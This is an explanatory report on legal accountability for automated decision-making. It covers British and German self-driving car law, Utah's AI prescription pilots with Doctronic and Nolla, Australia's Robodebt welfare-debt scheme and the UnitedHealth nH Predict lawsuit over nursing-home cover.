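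Germany gives part of this job to an individual. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each driverless car to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the car could pass only by breaking a traffic rule, it has to stop safely and propose a way round, which the supervisor accepts or refuses. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly. The car's registered keeper compensates victims without proof of fault. Requiring approval makes it clear who made an unusual decision. But a supervisor who approves a bad proposal from a poor camera view could become a moral crumple zone. Britain reduces that risk by putting the duty on the operator.

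California has had to decide how police should handle traffic violations by driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo robotaxi that had made an illegal U-turn near a drink-driving checkpoint. There was no driver to ticket, so they could only report the mistake to Waymo.

Since July 2026, a Californian law passed in 2024 has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fixed fine, but the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit. In Britain the same U-turn by an authorised car would be a traffic infraction, and the regulator could fine the company for it.

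### Handover time, data and penalties

The Act sets no minimum number of seconds for a handover. It requires a period long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it, and the time people need varies a great deal. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The UN rules on automated lane keeping let a car begin its emergency stop 10 seconds after demanding that the driver take over, which is too soon for the slowest drivers in that study.

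The best reply is that a missed demand to take over should not be dangerous, because the car has to cope safely without the user. This requirement protects other people on the road better than it protects the user, who can still face charges if the car stopped as required and somebody was hurt. Ministers could solve much of this problem by requiring longer periods for users to take over. The draft safety principles do not cover handovers, which the Department for Transport has left to later rules.

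Many disputes will depend on data that the company holds, such as when the car issued its demand and whether the feature was still on. Under the Act, ministers "may" require companies to share data with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers, although a briefing by the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS, 2024) described the Act as mandating data sharing. Passing on data obtained under these rules is an offence unless authorised, and nothing guarantees that a victim or an accused user will see it. The regulator, by contrast, can demand documents and summon employees for interview, and independent inspectors can investigate crashes without assigning blame, as the NTSB does.

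In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee called for clear data-sharing plans from robotaxi companies and doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London. techUK replied that the committee had given too little weight to the technology's record and to existing safeguards. The record is good, and the Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. But the department's own draft principles call for comparisons with similar places, which supports the committee's caution.

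The Act's heaviest penalties for companies are for giving the government false safety information or withholding information they have to provide. Individuals convicted of this offence face up to five years in prison. The maximum is 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent, but a company can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers who consented to the basic, five-year offence are also guilty of it. So is any employee whom the company has nominated as responsible for the information, unless that employee can prove they were diligent. A company could nominate someone junior, but that person has to agree.

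A company that designs a car badly but reports on it honestly commits none of these offences. If the car killed someone, prosecutors could charge the company with corporate manslaughter, but they would have to prove a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part. Otherwise the company faces fines. Parliament left the maximum to later regulations, which may tie it to turnover. Until ministers set that maximum, nobody can tell whether a fine would worry a large manufacturer.

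Suspension is a stronger threat, and the law allows it after a single traffic infraction. It would stop a robotaxi fleet from earning money without drivers, whereas private owners would have to drive their cars themselves. Ministers might still hesitate to switch off a feature that thousands of people had paid for.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Nobody in Britain has yet been a user-in-charge, because the transport secretary cannot authorise a car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. The department is still considering responses to its draft. The law firm CMS expects the full system to be running in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

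Some parts of the Act take effect sooner. From 7 January 2027, a business that markets a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" without authorisation will commit an offence punishable by up to two years in prison, as Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) explains. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers without a driver. The permits come in stages, as Utah's permissions for medical AI do. Transport for London must consent to any taxi-like service in London, but the law treats six weeks without an answer as consent. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wants stronger powers and a cap on the number of robotaxis, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*.

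Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator had completed even the first stage of a permit in London by September. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers that month under ordinary private hire licences instead. Each car has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout the journey. According to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), the driver's presence also appears to rule out automatic compensation from the insurer, so a pedestrian hit by one of these cars may have to prove that somebody was negligent.

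## Software permitted to prescribe: Utah's medical pilots

American states require a licensed professional to prescribe medicines, but Utah has promised not to enforce that rule against a few named companies whose software prescribes them. Doctronic, a New York start-up, launched a pilot around the start of 2026 in which AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began issuing first-time prescriptions for acne.

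### A promise not to enforce the law

Utah has not changed its rule on who may prescribe, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" that relax particular rules for one company for a limited time. The agency that regulates the industry must also join each agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which normally acts against people who practise medicine without a licence. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions, as JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports.

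Doctronic's contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. All three parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The division agrees not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, but only when the company's AI renews prescriptions in the agreed way. Doctronic's other services, such as its $39 video visits with physicians, stay under the ordinary rules. The agreement runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. The office can end it at any time for any reason, which would end Doctronic's protection.

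Under the contract, the division also will not discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only part in a renewal was to be its named prescriber and who had no direct contact with the patient. In professional discipline, this is nearly the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the state has agreed in advance not to punish the person nearest the decision. A patient could still try to sue that clinician.

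Utah can waive only its own rules, not those of the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Some experts think Doctronic's system falls under the FDA's authority, and the company's executives would not say whether they had asked the agency for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has taken no position on the pilot.

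### From pill bottle to pharmacy

A patient running out of a blood pressure drug, for example, creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a national database of prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

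Otherwise the software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what side effects the patient has noticed and what else they take. It also asks about allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it must pass the case to a physician. The patient and the pharmacist can each ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees a label identifying the renewal as AI-approved.

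The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It may renew about 190 medicines, including statins, antidepressants and contraceptives, but also apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says that a patient may mention a headache or a rash during a routine renewal, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

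The software usually has to do this without the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but a full record might show that the patient's kidneys are failing or that a specialist stopped the drug last month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to records, but its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommends that Doctronic only encourage it, or offer a free video visit instead. The office pointed out that clinicians often approve renewals in batches with little individual review, and that Utah's pharmacists may already give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. The comparison is fair, though the office concedes that pharmacists talk to patients face to face and the software does not.

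The officials also argued that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most, but their proposals later in the same memo undermine this argument. They proposed requiring current laboratory results for patients on apixaban and two similar drugs, and a blood test for patients starting to renew chlorthalidone, a diuretic. All four drugs were on the list, as was flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, which they proposed removing.

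### When the physicians step back

Doctronic's contract reduces physician review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Under the signed contract, physicians' initial review covers 250 patients across 190 drugs. That is little more than one patient per drug, so the software could start renewing some medicines on its own before any physician had seen it handle them. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported a rule that is not in the contract, under which physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The drug list has at least nine classes, so that rule would mean reviewing at least 2,250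 prescriptions in advance.

In the first phase, the software makes recommendations and a physician decides. In the second, a patient may have taken the pills for days before anyone reviews the case. In the third, if physicians sample 5% of renewals, a mistaken one has a one-in-20 chance of being reviewed. Doctronic must measure how often physicians agree with the software, but the contract sets no minimum agreement rate for moving to the next phase, so officials will decide what is good enough.

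The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months in, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A physician had approved every renewal so far, although news reports in January had described an AI that renewed prescriptions without physicians. In July the company expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, which would require a written change to the contract.

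### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which would work out as follows for 1,000 requests.

| What the software did | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
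| Escalated to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought it overcautious) |

The real sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

Agreement shows that a physician who saw the information the software had gathered would have made the same choice. This is a useful check because a system that often renewed drugs recklessly would have a low agreement rate. But if the software failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention it, the reviewer wouldn't know about it either. Reviewers who know what the software recommended may also lean towards it. They may have a legal motive to agree, since mock jurors have judged radiologists more harshly for missing something that an AI had found.

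Doctronic also reports a higher approval rate, in which at least one of two physicians approved 97% of recommended renewals, or about 698 of the 720. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second reviews could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it.

The second reviews still suggest that some of the first physicians' objections had substance. If the objections had reflected only random differences between reviewers, the second physicians should have approved about 91% of those 65 cases, or 59. They approved about 43, though with so few cases this is only suggestive.

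State of Utah slides prepared for the medical board report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is about the best result a system can get on a test of agreement with physicians. To find out whether the system is safe, the state will have to track the outcomes of patients who use it and compare them with those of patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way.

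According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. A physician had authorised every renewal, so this is evidence about the software and the physicians together. Detecting a rare harm would also take many more patients. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, the usual approximation for 95% confidence).

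The office had no robust evidence of benefits either, because it had left most of those measurements to later phases. The benefits could be large. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting the prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. A renewal service would prevent only some of those deaths, but refusing to automate renewals also harms some patients.

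Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now escalates. The state is in no hurry to see this change. The tuned system would differ from the one the physicians reviewed, so Doctronic would have to measure agreement again.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at every refill, and that patients who keep refilling without this assessment may spend years on the wrong treatment. They also complained that they had heard about the agreement only once the system was live. Officials could have told them earlier, because the parties had signed the agreement ten weeks before the public announcement.

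The state refused the next day. The heads of its AI office and licensing division replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. They offered to share data and consult the board on future proposals.

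Their main point is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but not to the board's objection to unsupervised renewals, because the first phase is meant to prepare for later ones without that safeguard. The state was right about its authority, though. The board's members know far more about prescribing than the officials do, but the law gives them no veto over these agreements. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the call for suspension in May. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

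National medical associations object to unsupervised AI more generally. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Politico in January that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. HealthDay (2026) reported that by November he was saying that AI which practises medicine alone should meet the same high standards as people, and that he did not think it could. Michelle Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) quotes associations of physicians and pharmacists as saying that AI "should NOT be making care decisions." Physicians also have a professional interest in keeping renewal work, although Mello notes that they often do it unpaid.

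Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, would accept AI prescribers if they had to earn a licence through rigorous testing, as doctors do. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services, which would at least allow a medical regulator to suspend a service's licence.

### Who pays for a bad renewal

Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. Anyone harmed keeps whatever legal remedies they would otherwise have. Doctronic must also indemnify the office and the licensing division, so if a patient sued either agency over the pilot, the company would have to cover the cost.

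Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, objects that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability when a prescribing error injures a patient. Normally the physician who signs a prescription is responsible for it. She told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

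Her objection is sound, because keeping a patient's existing remedies does not settle what those remedies are. In an ordinary malpractice case, the patient has to show that a clinician owed them a duty of care and fell below the professional standard. If no clinician made the decision, the patient might argue that Doctronic owed the same duty, that its software was a defective product, or that the named prescriber should have checked, but Doctronic could contest all three arguments. The state could have removed much of the doubt by adding a clause in which Doctronic accepted the legal duties of a prescriber.

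Doctronic's terms of service made this worse. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May memo, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. American courts have often refused to enforce such waivers in medical care, but an injured patient would have had to contest the waiver first. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's slides for the board list updated terms that "clarify liability" among the improvements made to the pilot.

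Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance for its AI. Becker's Hospital Review, again citing Politico, reported that the policy holds the system to the same standard of accountability as a physician. The report did not name the insurer or give the policy's limit or exclusions, so it is unclear whether the policy would cover, for example, a fault that affected thousands of renewals at once. The contract does not require Doctronic to keep the policy.

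Liability insurance generally pays only when the insured party is legally liable. Doctronic advertised malpractice cover while telling patients in its terms that it could not be liable for malpractice.

An earlier medical AI company took a clearer position on liability. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the images. Its developer accepted liability for the system's errors when clinics used it as intended, and carried malpractice insurance. Since 2019 the AMA has asked developers of autonomous clinical AI to do the same. The company could judge its risk more easily because IDx-DR looked for one disease and had been tested against independent experts in a trial of 900 people. Doctronic's software has to account for about 190 drugs and anything else its patients are taking.

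### Acne prescriptions in a clinician's name

Nolla Health's pilot began on 5 October 2026. Adults with mild or moderate acne photograph their faces from five angles and give a medical history. The app then scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. The agreement excludes pills, and the app must turn away some patients, including those who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

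The decision is harder than a renewal because no clinician has already judged that the drug suits the patient. But the likely harm is much smaller, since the usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Utah approved two other health pilots at the same time, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy.

Nolla's stages resemble Doctronic's. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, then at least 10% each month. Unlike Doctronic, Nolla has numerical targets. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), its software must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time to advance, and must miss no "hard stops", cases where the patient should not have the drug. Doctronic would fail a 95% test if only its first reviewers' judgments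 counted but pass if its second reviewers' judgments counted too, so such a target also needs a rule about whose agreement counts.

The requirement to miss no hard stops is weaker than it sounds, because few patients may have one. Suppose that 10 of the first 100 patients should not get the drug, and that the software misses one in ten such cases on average. It would have about a 35% chance of catching all ten (0.9^10). Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could make up for the small number of patients if they included enough hard stops.

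Every prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it, Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times. A pharmacist or regulator with a question knows whom to call, and the record also identifies the prescription as AI-initiated. But a prescriber's name normally means that this person judged the drug suitable, and in the last stage as many as nine in ten prescriptions could go out without a physician seeing them. The clinician's authority over those prescriptions would be almost entirely formal. The division has promised relief from discipline here too, but a patient might still sue the clinician, because malpractice law applies more easily to a clinician than to an app. The AI label would at least be evidence that the clinician had not made the decision.

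The medical board had more influence this time. Nolla met its members before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, preserves patients' remedies more narrowly than Doctronic's but puts stronger limits on the company's terms of service. Doctronic's contract preserves the remedies of anyone "harmed" by the AI, whereas Nolla's covers only people who are "physically harmed" and excludes remedies under any law that the agreement waives. Someone whose face photographs leaked would have to rely on a more general clause, which keeps Nolla subject to every law not expressly waived. However, Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim or limit its liability for "physical, medical, or legal harm" caused by the AI's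 outputs, and the company had to show its terms to the office before launch. Doctronic's contract had no such safeguard, and the state found the malpractice waiver only after the service had opened to patients.

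## Automated decisions about benefits and care: Robodebt and nH Predict

Before any patient used Doctronic's software, Utah set out which prescriptions it could renew. Australia, by contrast, automated its recovery of welfare overpayments without making sure the calculation was lawful. Under the system, known as Robodebt, the government demanded money from more than 400,000 people, many of whom owed nothing. In the United States, patients are suing the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool's predictions to end their cover, which the company denies.

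### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on how much the recipient earns in each fortnight. Robodebt compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax office records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no better information, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights it covered, a method called income averaging. When this suggested an overpayment, a debt notice went out "without human oversight", according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

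Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then lost her job and drew a benefit of A$550 a fortnight from January to June. She correctly reported no earnings while on the benefit. Her employer's tax record covers the whole year, and the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (the real formula was slightly more complicated). She earned A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over the year.

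| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged wages | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on her real wages | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged wages | None | A$100 |

The system calculates that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The department also added a 10% penalty to some debts, which would bring her bill to A$6,435.

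Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people often claim benefits because their work has stopped or become irregular, so the method was least reliable for the people the government applied it to.

### The burden of proof

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records was usually a reason for an official to investigate, and the official could ask the employer for payroll records. Robodebt left this work to the recipient. The department could look as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, so some people had to find payslips that were five or more years old. A person who had moved house and never saw the department's letter could be billed on the averaged figures.

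Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament, described people who spent years trying to prove that they owed nothing. Normally the party claiming a debt has to prove it. The government conceded this in November 2019, when Deanna Amato, a benefit recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. With the government's agreement, the court declared that averaged income could not support the conclusion that she owed the money. Her failure to produce payslips did not make up for the lack of evidence.

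Tribunals had been telling the department much the same for years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many first-tier decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Those decisions were unpublished, and each settled only one person's debt. The department did not appeal them to the next tier, which would have published its reasoning. It could therefore keep billing people who hadn't appealed, even after losing to those who had.

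### Repayment and compensation

Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. Estimates of the number of victims vary, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000.

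In 2020 the government cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging and settled a class action for A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and A$112 million was compensation, an average of less than A$300 per person. In September 2025, after the royal commission had uncovered evidence that the claimants did not have when they settled, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, or a little over A$1,000 each. Felicity de Somerville, interviewed in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning.

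Taxpayers covered all of this. The ministers and officials who ran the scheme have not had to contribute.

### What happened to the officials

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the royal commission. In her 2023 report, she called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). She found that averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

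Holmes also found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why officials no longer thought the scheme needed new legislation. She found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department that ran the scheme, had done nothing of substance on learning of the legal problem, and that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Morrison and Tudge rejected the findings against them.

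A royal commission can question people under oath, but it cannot punish them. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. According to Curtis in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, the NACC reasoned that the royal commission had already fully explored their conduct and that the NACC could not impose sanctions either. The NACC reopened the matter after its inspector criticised how its commissioner had handled a conflict of interest.

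In March 2026 the NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) summarises what each had done. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials from another department during preparation of the 2015 cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at that other department, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, and referred no one for prosecution, according to the welfare group ACOSS (2026).

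Both corruption findings are about deceiving other officials, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act likewise punishes companies most heavily for misleading the government. Deliberate deception is easier to condemn than a failure to check. But if officials are punished only for hiding legal advice, they have a reason not to ask for it.

In 2024 the public service's disciplinary inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those who had left the service, including Campbell, could not face penalties such as fines or demotion.

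### When a computer's decision is an official's

Australian law attributed Robodebt's decisions to the head of the department. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows computer programs to make decisions under the department head's control, if the head arranges it, and treats each decision as the head's own. Several other Australian statutes, including the Migration Act, have similar provisions.

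These provisions let the person affected appeal against a program's decision just as they could against an official's. They do not require the department head to look at any of the decisions, so the head can have only formal authority over thousands of cases. They also do not make an unlawful calculation lawful, so if an official could not establish a debt by averaging income, a program acting in the official's name could not do so either.

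Where no such provision applies, a court may conclude that nobody made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter saying that a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, would settle what he owed. He borrowed money and paid on time. The Tax Office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he owed more than A$300,000 in further interest. An official had entered information into a template system but had not seen the letter before it went out.

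Two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the Tax Office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. The letter expressed a conclusion, but no official had reached it. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change because automated systems increasingly produce outcomes without anyone thinking about the individual case.

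The majority reasonably worried about letting a clerical error cancel a large tax bill, but their test suits cases where human thought is missing by accident. An agency that automates its letters removes that thought deliberately, and under the test it could then disown the letters that cost it money. A welfare recipient could not reject the program's decision in the same way, because section 6A made it official. Parliament could correct this imbalance by making agencies answer for whatever their systems send, except for mistakes that the recipient should have noticed. Holmes recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in March 2026.

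### How nH Predict works

Older Americans can receive Medicare, the public health insurance programme, through private "Medicare Advantage" plans. UnitedHealth is a large provider of these plans. After a serious illness or injury, a patient may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility. The insurer then reviews whether to keep paying for the stay. If it stops, the patient has to leave or pay the bill.

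NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, manages these reviews using nH Predict. According to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023), the tool looks for similar cases among 6 million earlier patients, matching them by age, diagnosis, physical function and where they live. It then estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and where they are likely to go next.

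According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the forecast to arrange support such as home care and safety equipment. The forecast also helps the coordinator choose a date for reviewing whether the stay is still medically necessary. On that date, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a physician, known as a medical director. Coordinators are not allowed to deny care. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

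### What the patients allege

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

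The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians. It also alleges that managers set a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from it. For a projected stay of 20 days, that margin is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to a coordinator's average rather than to each patient, a coordinator who let one patient stay longer would have to move another out sooner. If this allegation is true, coordinators had formal authority to approve more days but could lose their jobs for using it.

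The complaint also alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Of 1,000 denials, that would be two appeals, and their results are weak evidence about the other 998, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The allegation therefore does not support the "90% error rate" claimed in social media posts. UnitedHealth has also objected that the 90% figure seems to describe Medicare Advantage insurers in general.

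The reversals are still a bad sign. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites a federal review in which insurers reversed 97% of the appealed nursing home denials that naviHealth had processed. If a physician reviews each case individually, more than 3% of appealed denials should be upheld, even when only the strongest cases go to appeal. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This increase does not isolate the tool's effect, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

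### The company's answer

UnitedHealth says that only physicians deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. In 2025, a judge recorded that the company "denies any use of nH Predict". The judge may have been shortening a narrower denial, since the company later said that coordinators do use the tool.

If that account is accurate, the forecast could still affect who loses cover. If two patients are recovering equally slowly, but one has a forecast of 15 days and the other 30, the coordinator may schedule a review of the first much earlier. The physician who receives the first patient's file may never see the forecast and may judge the case on its merits, but the second patient has not yet had to justify staying. Coordinators can use their clinical judgement to change these dates, so the plaintiffs need to show how often coordinators did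 so and what happened to those coordinators afterwards.

### The claims that survived

The plaintiffs had not finished Medicare's four-level appeals process, which is normally required before suing, but Judge John Tunheim excused them in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that came near the end of the process so that none could reach a court. At that stage of a case, a judge must assume such allegations are true. If they are, UnitedHealth avoided an authoritative ruling in much the same way as Australia's welfare department had.

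Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, including those under state laws that require insurers to handle insurance claims reasonably. Federal Medicare law displaces state rules on the same subject. The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith. Both depend on a statement in UnitedHealth's policy documents for customers that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care.

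The court will therefore decide whether UnitedHealth kept a promise, not whether it is reasonable to let software determine how long a patient stays in a nursing home. An insurer that never made the promise, or that deleted it from next year's documents, might not face this claim. Still, the promise raises a hard question about delegation, because it is doubtful that a nurse who has to follow a forecast to keep their job "makes" the decision in the sense a customer would expect.

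In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about the tool's goals, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) also covers coordinators' performance reviews, pay and discipline, and the company's internal AI review board. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or data. This division is sensible because the case is about who made the decisions, and the staff's incentives should reveal more about that than the code would.

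Neither side had questioned any witnesses under oath by August 2026, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). The two sides were then arguing about damages. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes one measure of damages as the amount that customers overpaid for their plans. UnitedHealth replies that regulators approved its rates, and that a court cannot award damages by supposing that they would have approved lower ones. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask for class action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Another insurer, Humana, faces a similar class action over the same tool.

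### Laws that require a clinician

Several states have responded by requiring a person to make any denial. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity, and has barred insurers from leaving the decision to AI. Texas prohibits using an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally and exercise independent medical judgement.

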